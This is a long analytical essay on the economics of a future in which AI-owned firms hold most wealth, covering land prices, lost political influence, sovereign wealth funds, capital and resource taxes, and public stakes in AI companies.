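Hanson imagines an economy of *ems*, computer emulations of human brains, which vastly outnumber people. According to the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016), people contribute nothing to this economy but still have most of its wealth, so the scenario is weak evidence about what a tiny share would be like. Caplan also doubts that people would be safe, because ems live through years in a single day. If ems ran a thousand times faster than people, a thousand em generations would pass in one human generation, and a 0.1% risk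 of conflict in each would bring the total risk to 63%. The assumption that property is respected excludes this risk of violence.

Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs might come to own almost everything. They think people could still be immensely wealthy by present standards if they traded with the AIs, much as South Korea grew rich by trading with bigger economies. They don't guarantee this, because trading with people could stop being worthwhile for the AIs.

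Zvi says he would happily let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth, nobody he loved aged or died, and the political order was stable. He also thinks people without capital would need some kind of transfer, because without one they would starve even as goods got cheaper and better.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, estimate how large such transfers could be. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in the answer. They calculate that if American output grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying $150,000 to each of about 265 million adults would cost about $40 trillion, or 13% of the enlarged economy. After thousandfold growth, the same payment would take 0.13%. In either case, the government must be able to tax the machine economy,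 whoever owns it.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The optimistic example doesn't explain how people came to have a 0.001% share. If they owned everything at the start and their endowment stayed fixed, millionfold growth would reduce their share to 0.0001% and leave them no richer. To become ten times richer, they must have reinvested some of their returns or received part of the new claims. The example therefore assumes that people have already had some success in limiting the fall in their share.

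Owners of a fixed endowment could also gain if automation raises the return on their assets. Someone with 100 units who spends a 4% return consumes 4 a year. If the return rises to 30% and the assets keep their value, that person can consume 30 a year, even though their share of total wealth falls as fast as before. But this gain happens only once, and it goes to people whose assets become more productive, which excludes most homeowners and the quarter of Americans who have no wealth.

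What people can buy depends on which prices change. Machines could make clothes and medicines in almost any quantity, so a fixed endowment should buy at least as much of them as before. But in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell lists things that machines cannot multiply, including natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths for private jets. If the price of something rises in proportion to total wealth, the amount a person can buy depends only on that person's share.

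### Land for an owner and for a tenant

Suppose Rosa and Karl each have $200,000. Rosa owns a $100,000 plot of land and has the rest in bonds. Karl has only bonds and rents an identical plot for 4% of its value, or $4,000 a year. The bonds pay 4%, so Karl's income is $8,000. Both spend all their bond income. Total wealth then grows a thousandfold, while ordinary goods cost the same.

| Rise in land prices | Price of a plot | Rosa's wealth | Plots Karl could buy | Karl's rent compared with his income |
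|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $200,000 | 2 | Half |
| 32-fold | $3.2 million | $3.3 million | 1/16 | 16 times |
| 1,000-fold | $100 million | $100.1 million | 1/500 | 500 times |

In the last row, nobody has taken anything from Karl, and his money buys as many shoes as ever, but he can't afford anywhere to live. Rosa has kept half her original share of total wealth. She can stay where she is if nobody taxes the land. A yearly property tax of 1% would cost her $1 million, which is 250 times what her bonds pay, so she would have to sell some of the plot or borrow against it.

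If Karl became ten times richer, as in the optimistic example, he would have $2 million. He could buy ten times as many shoes as before but only a hundredth as much land, or 2% of a plot. That might be enough for a home, because robots could cheaply build a 50-storey tower with one flat on each floor. With his original $200,000, he would need a 500-storey tower.

The thousandfold rise is an extreme case. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* predicts that land on Earth will "balloon in value" if humanity spreads through space, because nobody can make more of it. Trammell and Patel imagine a narrower rise, in which quadrillionaires bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but take no interest in the million or so family homes around Kansas City.

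Substitutes also limit prices. Forethought gives the example of Coca-Cola's original drink, which fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today. The company could restrict the drink's supply, but other firms kept inventing new drinks. Similarly, farmers learned to grow more food on less land. A very large rise in the price of ordinary living space therefore seems unlikely as long as machines can be put elsewhere. It would be much more likely if industry wanted Earth's surface for solar panels and expansion into space were slow.

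### Being outbid for necessities

Food would not stay cheap if land became that expensive. Suppose the rent of a wheat field adds 5 cents to the price of a loaf. If rents rise a thousandfold, they add $50, however cheaply robots plough the field and bake the bread. Growing crops under lamps would save land but use a lot of electricity, which people would also be bidding against machines to buy.

People starved in this way in the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed at least two million, though the economist Amartya Sen estimated that the food supply was only about 5% below its average over the previous five years. Wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta and pushed up the price of rice, and rural labourers whose wages had not kept up couldn't buy it. Some historians think Sen underestimated the shortage, but in most accounts rising prices still left people whose incomes stood still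 unable to buy food.

An AI-owned firm could leave people hungry without wanting to, by outbidding them for farmland.

### Harm from neighbours

Property law protects people against some kinds of damage. The owner of a house can usually sue a factory next door if its smoke or noise makes the house unpleasant to live in. Courts are much worse at dealing with a million factories that each warm the planet by an undetectable amount. Industry could also take up the surrounding countryside, use most of the water and crowd the roads without entering anyone's land.

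Bargaining would not solve this if people were poor relative to the industry. Suppose humans own 0.1% of all wealth, and a project would raise total wealth by 1% but make Earth too hot to live on. Even if people offered everything they had to stop it, they could pay only a tenth of what the project was worth to its owners. A court or regulator would let the project go ahead if it measured costs and benefits by what each side would pay.

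The outcome would be different if people had a legal right to a habitable planet. The project's owners would then have to buy people's consent, and people could refuse any price, so the size of the human share wouldn't matter. But existing property rights don't clearly include such a right, and respecting them wouldn't create one.

Salib and Goldstein admit that humans might be doomed if covering the whole Earth with solar panels were by far the cheapest way for AIs to get energy. They are more hopeful if power from space costs about the same, because a small payment might then be enough to move the industry elsewhere. Humans might be able to afford that payment with even 0.1% of a very large total stock of wealth.

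### Losing a say in public decisions

Some goods are valuable only for beating someone else. Trammell calls these *contest goods* and counts legal services, marketing, military equipment, and political or religious persuasion among them. If the chance of winning a campaign depends on a side's share of total spending, then people who become ten times richer while their opponents become a million times richer have lost most of their influence. Trammell notes that some contests are different. Once both sides in a lawsuit have enough good lawyers, the evidence may decide the case, and further spending would be nearly useless.

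Barnett and colleagues think that money has little political power. They cite research finding that campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and they argue that if the rich controlled politics, they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago. This is good evidence about present democracies, but those democracies also need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A government that got 99.9% of its revenue from AI-owned firms would lose much less by ignoring people.

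They also compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens get a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. Qatar shows that a small minority can live very well from other people's work. But Qataris also own the country's gas and run its government, so the comparison is reassuring only if humans keep similar ownership of resources and control of government.

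Trammell and Patel discuss an argument that democracy spread because industry gave workers economic power, and that democracy would therefore disappear once workers were no longer needed. They reply that the ability to cause destruction also gives people power, and that a society might find a safe way to share this power widely. They compare this to going to the gym after machines have taken over physical work. They don't describe a political equivalent of the gym, and it is hard to think of one.

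Votes may protect people better than money or threats. If humans alone could vote and officials obeyed the results, people could own almost nothing and still decide how much to tax AI-owned firms. Zvi doubts that this would last once the electorate had neither economic nor military power.

### Losing influence over the future

Christiano worries about influence passing to machines with alien values even if people are safe and comfortable, because he thinks the shift could irreversibly and severely limit what the future could be. In terms he takes from Bostrom, the world would end with a whimper rather than a bang. This could happen without any single event going wrong, and every transfer of wealth could be voluntary.

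People could also lose influence to other people. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a permanently static society in which everyone is comfortable but nobody can change their position. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives reasons to worry less about inequality in space. There are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, so the billionaires would need other people to settle their worlds and might have to compete for settlers by offering better conditions. This competition would not help people if the owners were AIs, which could fill their worlds with copies of themselves.

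### Would a peaceful loss be wrong?

Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize authors, has argued separately that a very small share need not harm people, as long as they keep their rights and their wealth. He thinks the freedoms someone deserves should depend on the kind of mind they have, not on whether it is biological. We let children grow up, gain adult freedoms and become powerful, and he sees no good reason to refuse the same to an AI with a comparable mind. He also thinks much of the work on making AI serve human wishes follows a logic similar to that of parents genetically designing children to serve them for life, which would horrify most people.

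Barnett's argument requires AIs to have preferences or experiences that matter morally. He expects them to, but nobody can yet establish this. His argument also requires people to escape the harms described above. He excludes some of them. For example, he would not call a transition peaceful if AIs heated the atmosphere until everyone died. He also cites the many aristocrats who prospered individually as their class declined, though that fits Britain better before the grain slump than during it.

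Another difficulty, which Christiano raises, is that wanting machines to be free and to pursue their own aims is itself a human preference, and he thinks it unwise to assume that machines would share it. If they did not, people who let wealth pass to machines out of tolerance could bring about a future without that tolerance.

Patel's view is nearly the opposite of Barnett's. According to Zvi, Patel thinks it would be wrong for Larry Page's heirs to own galaxies even if everyone else could earn $10 million a year. In a note on his essay with Trammell, Patel says it is "weird how little thought has gone into what to do" about such inequality. His position holds only if equality matters for its own sake or the owners did nothing to deserve so much. The second claim is easy to defend if nearly all income comes from inherited capital.

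It is less clear what equality requires if the owners are AIs. Suppose there are a trillion AIs with minds like ours, and 8 billion people. If every mind should have the same amount, the fair human share is 0.8%. An egalitarian who objects to that figure has to explain why AIs should count for less. Zvi similarly sees no reason why human minds should have roughly equal claims while more capable AI minds have none.

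People might also suffer from knowing how much others have. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson thinks happiness depends mostly on comparison, and that social media has made people feel worse off by showing them the lives of the rich. Zvi cites a recent review in *Nature* that found economic inequality does not by itself mean poor well-being or mental health. No such study can include anything like the inequality considered here, so the question remains open. Thompson suggests that distance might help, because few people would envy the owner of a galaxy they never saw.

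Thompson's main doubts concern the whole scenario:

- If AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots.
- It seems odd that such capable AI would still be under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025.
- People have always found new work. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, compared with about 1% two centuries later.

The first doubt rests on the assumption that whoever owns the robots will supply people who can't pay. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* replies that abundance would still be finite, so someone would have to decide who gets what. The second doubt, that property rights would not be respected, may well be right, but it leaves open what would happen if they were.

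Thompson supports the third by claiming that humans will always want things made or done by other humans. In a conversation with Patel in June 2026, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment that provides some evidence for this. People paid much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply, but the price of the AI print did not change.

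Such work could help people who own nothing, since richer people would pay them for it. But it can't raise the human share of wealth if all the customers are human, because the money only moves from one person to another. Patel adds that people would also spend money on machine-made goods, while machines would have no reason to buy coffee from a human barista. For Thompson's argument to hold, AIs would also have to want something from people.

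### How small is negligible?

For subsistence and comfort, the share people need falls as the economy grows, unless the things they need become more expensive. The share of all income needed is

s = c × p ÷ G

Here c is the present cost of the purpose as a fraction of world output, G is the factor by which output grows, and p is the factor by which the price of what people need rises relative to other prices.

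The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $9 trillion a year, or roughly 5% of world output after adjusting for differences in the cost of living. A comfortable $50,000 a year for everyone would cost about twice present world output. The last column of the table assumes a tenth of the cost is for things whose price rises as fast as output, such as land in the extreme case.

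| Purpose | Share needed after thousandfold growth | After millionfold growth | If a tenth of the cost rises with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | 0.005% | 0.000005% | At least 0.5% |
| Comfort | 0.2% | 0.0002% | At least 20% |

If wages have vanished and everyone earns the same return, these are also shares of wealth. With stable prices, the 0.001% in the optimistic example is five times what comfort requires. If a tenth of the cost rises with output, the same 0.001% is a five-hundredth of what people need to survive. They could give up most scarce luxuries, but not food or housing. The table's figures also depend on an equal division among people. If the median person had a tenth of the average, every figure would have to be ten times higher for that person to reach the standard.

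The political influence that money can buy depends on what others spend, so economic growth does not lower the share of wealth needed for it. British company law gives a rough idea of the share required. Shareholders with 5% of the votes can demand a meeting, those with more than 25% can block a change to the company's constitution, and those with more than half can replace the directors. If public decisions followed wealth in a similar way, a human share below a few percent would carry negligible influence, though people would need no particular share if decisions followed human votes.

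Whether a very small share of control over the future would harm someone depends on what they hope to achieve. A share of 0.001% of the galaxy's 400 billion stars is 4 million stars, more than enough for someone who wants humanity to survive and flourish somewhere. But someone who cares about what happens around all the other stars, including whether anyone suffers there, would lose nearly everything with a 0.001% share and half of it with a 50% share.

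## Choosing measures to keep the human share from falling

A measure can raise the human share of wealth by making human holdings grow faster, by making other owners' holdings grow more slowly, or by giving people a larger part of new claims. Many proposals made with AI in mind do none of these because they address inequality among people. Taxing a rich person to pay a poor one can raise the typical person's share a great deal without changing the human share.

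### Better returns and more saving

In the earlier example of a boom, someone who could buy only listed companies lagged the average investor by almost 3 percentage points a year. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely so that small savers could pool their money, but taxpayers would then back riskier banks through deposit insurance. Governments could also make it easier for firms to list their shares, or tax firms that stay private more heavily. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to make it easier for workplace pension plans to hold private assets.

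Letting more people invest in fast-growing firms mostly changes which people own them. It raises the human share of wealth only if AIs would otherwise have held those stakes, or if people save more because they earn more.

Universal capital accounts give everyone some assets to start with. The United States began the largest such scheme in July 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump Accounts* (2026), the accounts invest in the stock market for a child, who can't withdraw the money before turning 18. Babies born from 2025 to 2028 can get $1,000 from the government. In October the Treasury enrolled every eligible child automatically, but parents still have to claim the account and request the $1,000. Researchers expect each step to lower participation, especially among poor families.

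The sums are small so far compared with the well over $150 trillion that American households own. dpa-AFX's *Nearly 70 Million Children Now Have A Trump Account* (2026) reports a White House figure of $4.5 billion in deposits, or about $64 per account, with more than half of it from philanthropists. In the same week, The Pulse of NH's *Trump announces ‘historic’ enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* gives only $2.2 billion. By late November the programme claimed more than $9 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Accounts Draw $1B From Families and Friends* (2026) notes that this includes commitments that donors may not have paid yet.

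The ban on early withdrawals may matter more for the human share than the gift does, because it stops people from spending the money. Trammell and Patel think a wider limit, a maximum spending rate, might be needed to keep people from permanently running down the assets that they and their heirs would live on.

### How Alaska and Norway save a resource

A public wealth fund saves on behalf of a whole population. Alaska and Norway each take part of the value of their oil and use it to buy shares and bonds around the world. They spend only some of the returns, so the fund remains after the oil runs out.

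Alaska's constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties. A statute raises this to half for leases issued after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Norway saves all of the state's net income from oil and gas. Oil companies still drill there even though the government taxes their profits at 78%.

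| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2026 | $91.9 billion (June) | $2.3 trillion (September) |
| Value per resident | About $124,000 | About $410,000 |
| Spending rule | At most 5% of a five-year average value | About 3% of value over time |
| Planned spending in 2027 | $4.0 billion | 608 billion kroner, or 2.7% |

Alaska's total is from Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). The fund earned $10.1 billion in the year to June and received only $535 million in new royalties. Norway's 2027 figure is a minority government's proposal, reported by Solsvik and Wagner (2026) in *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen*. Norway's fund received 327 billion kroner in 2025 and earned 2,362 billion on its investments, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026).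 It owns about 1.5% of the shares in listed companies worldwide, according to Hindustan Times' *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3* (2026), though Norway has less than 0.1% of the world's people.

These funds would still lose share in a fast-growing economy if they kept their present aims. The IMF explains that Norway's 3% spending rate corresponds to the fund's expected real return. A fund that spends its whole real return doesn't grow in real terms, apart from new oil money. To keep its share of total wealth, a fund can spend only the difference between its return and the growth rate of that wealth. With a 30% return and 27% growth, that is 3%. Norway's current rate would therefore preserve its share, but the fund would lose share if Norway raised the rate to match the higher return. Norway has adjusted the rate before, lowering it from 4% to 3% in 2017 when expected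 returns fell.

Norway's fund also buys no shares in private firms, so it misses their early growth. In principle, a state could go much further than either fund. Trammell and Patel point out that it could own all the capital and pay every citizen an income while AI entrepreneurs kept competing. The human share would be 100% by definition, but whether citizens benefited would depend on who controlled the state.

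### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a high, progressive and global tax on capital. They expect it to be politically easier than taxing wages, since nobody would need a reward for hard work any more and inherited fortunes seem less deserved.

A simple model shows what such a tax could achieve. Suppose the growth gap is g, the government taxes all wealth at a yearly rate t, and people receive the revenue in equal payments and reinvest all of it. If people hold a share s of total wealth, the tax on other owners raises that share by t(1−s) a year, and the growth gap lowers it by gs(1−s). The two effects balance when s = t/g. The table gives this share for the middle and high estimates of the gap.

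| Yearly tax on all wealth | Gap of 6 points | Gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 5% |
| 2% | 33% | 10% |
| 5% | 83% | 25% |

At a 30% return, even the 5% tax would take a sixth of an owner's income. But the result depends on people reinvesting the payments. If they spent them, a tax that fell equally on human and AI owners would slow the growth of their wealth by the same amount and leave the gap between their growth rates unchanged.

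Protecting people's incomes takes much less redistribution than keeping the human share from falling. In one scenario from Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, the economy grows by 10% a year for ten years while labour's share of output falls from 60% to 23%. A transfer of 5.3% of output would leave workers as a group no worse off than without AI. They would then receive 28% of output, less than half their former share.

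The same essay favours a broad tax on consumption. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would not discourage saving in a machine economy. But an owner who never consumes would not pay it. Zvi objects that AIs don't consume in the relevant sense, so the tax would speed up the loss of human wealth. Inheritance taxes, which Trammell and Patel also recommend, have a similar flaw because AIs leave no estates.

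The economist Brian Albrecht makes the main argument about efficiency in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He assumes that savers will spend their money unless they can earn a certain return after tax. If they want 5% and the tax takes half of all returns, they will pay only for machines that earn at least 10%. Fewer machines get built, each worker has less equipment, and wages fall. Worldwide coordination would stop capital from moving to another country, but savers still wouldn't pay for the missing machines. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the tax shrinks the capital stock.

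This objection is strong while most people live on wages, which could be true for decades, but it is weaker once wages are negligible. The tax would then slow growth, and Trammell and Patel accept that it would do so more than it would today, since saving would drive growth directly. But slower growth for everyone doesn't lower the human share. Albrecht's savers can also choose to enjoy their money now, while an AI firm that spends nothing on enjoyment would probably keep investing whatever the tax left it.

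Investors would have a strong reason to move their capital, though, and they could do it by building new machines abroad instead of shipping old ones. Suppose two countries have equal capital, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much capital after about eight years. At 30%, it takes about a year and a half. Automated factories need no local workers, so Trammell and Patel expect that they could also operate at sea or in space. A state keeps legal jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers, but it would have a harder time collecting tax from a firm with no assets on Earth.

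Powerful countries can pressure tax havens today. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments from the US to foreign banks that hid Americans' accounts, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because the havens' economies were small. Under full automation, the country with the lowest tax could attract enough capital to outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

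Countries have had mixed success in coordinating taxes. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals' profits, but in January 2026 they exempted American groups from its main provisions. Norway, Spain and Switzerland tax net wealth every year. In 2024, Brazil proposed a 2% minimum tax on billionaires at the G20, but the members promised only to cooperate.

Zvi thinks a wealth tax would be quite feasible on one planet if those with real power wanted it, since governments can restrict movements of capital. This is a reason to start early. If a state taxes AI-owned firms from the beginning, its revenue grows with them, but if it waits until their wealth has doubled ten times, the owners will be about a thousand times richer while the state's budget may have hardly changed.

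### Spending rules and limits on AI ownership

Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals, like the one American foundations face. If the state confiscated any required spending that an owner didn't do, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above some level. They call the idea "ham-fisted" but like its simplicity.

In the middle estimate, half of the 6-point gap comes from people spending 3% of their wealth while AIs spend nothing. If AIs had to spend 3% too, returns would still leak to them, but the human share would take 23 years instead of 18 to fall to 50%, and 154 years instead of 88 to reach 1%.

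Such a rule would be hard to write. Trammell and Patel admit that owners might "spend" on research, which is close to investment. AI firms could also pay one another for services nobody needed. Zvi expects owners to destroy resources to meet the requirement, causing enormous waste. A government could avoid both problems by counting only payments to people, but the rule would then in effect be a tax.

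Limits on what AIs may own would directly stop wealth from passing from humans to AIs. The simplest is to keep present law, under which AIs own nothing. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood, and a 2025 bill in Ohio would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. These measures don't address foundations that an AI manages and that no person can draw on. To address those, the law would have to require human beneficiaries who can collect from the fund, or limit the size and lifespan of funds without them.

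Two arguments against a complete ban on AI ownership are that property rights would give AIs a reason to keep the peace and would let them do business. A compromise might be to let AIs hold enough money for their running costs and to tax anything above that heavily. But a single country that allowed unlimited AI ownership could undo this, for the same reasons a tax haven can undo a capital tax.

### Taxing natural resources

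Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't make it scarcer. Trammell and Patel see these as good reasons to tax natural resources more than machines. But such a tax can't raise more than the resources earn. If an acre brings in $100 a year and the tax is $101, nobody will want to own the acre.

Natural resources earn about 5% of world income, so a tax that took all of those earnings would give people with no other income only 5% of the total. In an economy a thousand times larger, that would still be 50 times what the whole world earns now. The tax could therefore pay for a comfortable life for everyone, but it would not keep the human share high.

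Revenue from a resource tax would rise if machines became so plentiful that land, minerals and sunlight limited production, as Trammell and Patel expect will eventually happen. A government could therefore introduce the tax while it raises little money and most owners have little reason to fight it, and revenue would grow without a new law. Assessors would still have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system. Zvi supports a resource tax on Earth as a source of revenue, but says that among owners of galaxies it would hardly differ from a tax on wealth.

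### A stake in new claims

Suppose people start with all the wealth, 100 units, and keep it as a fixed endowment. A public fund starts with nothing and receives 10% of all new claims. It reinvests its returns, and every other new owner reinvests at the same rate, so the fund always holds a tenth of all wealth outside the endowment. After total wealth has doubled ten times, the fund holds 10,230 of 102,400 units.

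| Holdings | Share after 10 doublings | After 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed endowment | 0.1% | 1 part in a billion |
| Fund that reinvests everything | 10% | 10% |
| Same fund, but new claims end after 10 doublings and it then spends a tenth of its return | 10% | 2.7% |
| Same fund, but new claims end after 10 doublings and it then spends its whole return | 10% | 1 part in 10 million |

The fund is about 100 times as large as the endowment after ten doublings and about 100 million times as large after thirty. Its share can never exceed a tenth, so the percentage set in the founding agreement matters more than almost anything its managers do later. Once no unowned resources are left to claim, the spending rule matters just as much.

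Public stakes in AI companies were the closest proposal under discussion in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI firms, payable in shares. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* reports that a public fund would hold the shares and give the government a say in running the firms. President Trump also spoke of making the public "partners", and had in mind the coming share sales of OpenAI, Anthropic and the space company SpaceX. Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan* reports that industry figures had discussed stakes of 1 to 5%.

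The human share of wealth depends heavily on whether the public stake is 5% or 50%. In the middle case for energy from space, new resources are worth 26 times existing wealth, and AI-owned firms claim all of them. A public stake of 5% in those claims would leave people with about 8% of all wealth, and a stake of 50% would leave them with just over half.

Other governments were considering smaller stakes. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that India might take a small stake in Sarvam AI in return for public support. Kalash suggests governments could hold non-voting shares, or rights to buy shares later, in firms that use public computing or win public contracts.

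Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects to the oil model because AI companies are very different from the industries that finance Norway's and Alaska's funds. One difference is that an oil field can't move, while the next AI company can start in a country that demands no shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation and competition. A government that owned part of them would lose money whenever it restrained them.

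A stake in one company also does not protect against rivals or a subsidiary with different owners. For space, it would be safer to attach the public share to the claim itself, by making it a condition of every licence. The American space-mining act of 2015 imposes no royalty.

Such a condition is far cheaper for firms to accept in advance. Suppose ten firms have an equal chance of claiming resources that will be worth 1,000 units in thirty years, and a government asks for 10% of whatever the winner gets. Each firm's expected loss in thirty years is 10 units. For investors who require a 5% return, that is equivalent to losing about 2.3 units today, and for those who require 30%, less than a hundredth of a unit. If the government waits until one firm has won, the same demand costs that firm 100 units at once, and by then it may be rich enough to refuse.

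A fund that starts late also has less left to receive. If it begins after ten doublings, when only a twentieth of growth comes from new claims and the rest is other owners' reinvested returns, it will hold 5% after twenty more doublings instead of 10%.

But a firm that makes a cheap early promise will be tempted to break it later. Signing cost the firm a hundredth of a unit, backing out can save it 100 units, and the people it owes may have little power to stop it.

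This happened in Alaska even though the money goes to voters. A formula in state law used to set each resident's yearly dividend from the fund's performance, but Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers came to consider it unaffordable and abandoned it within the last decade. The legislature now chooses the amount, which for 2026 was $1,000 plus $200 of energy relief, according to El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026). In the year to June 2026, the legislature also did not make the transfer of about $1.5 billion that would have protected the fund's principal from inflation. The dividend formula and the inflation transfer were promised only in ordinary law, while the constitution's rules that the state must save a quarter of its royalties and may not spend the principal have lasted for fifty years.

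Shares that people already hold would be safer than a promise of future payments. The shares are existing property, so nobody can cancel them if owners and governments respect property at all.
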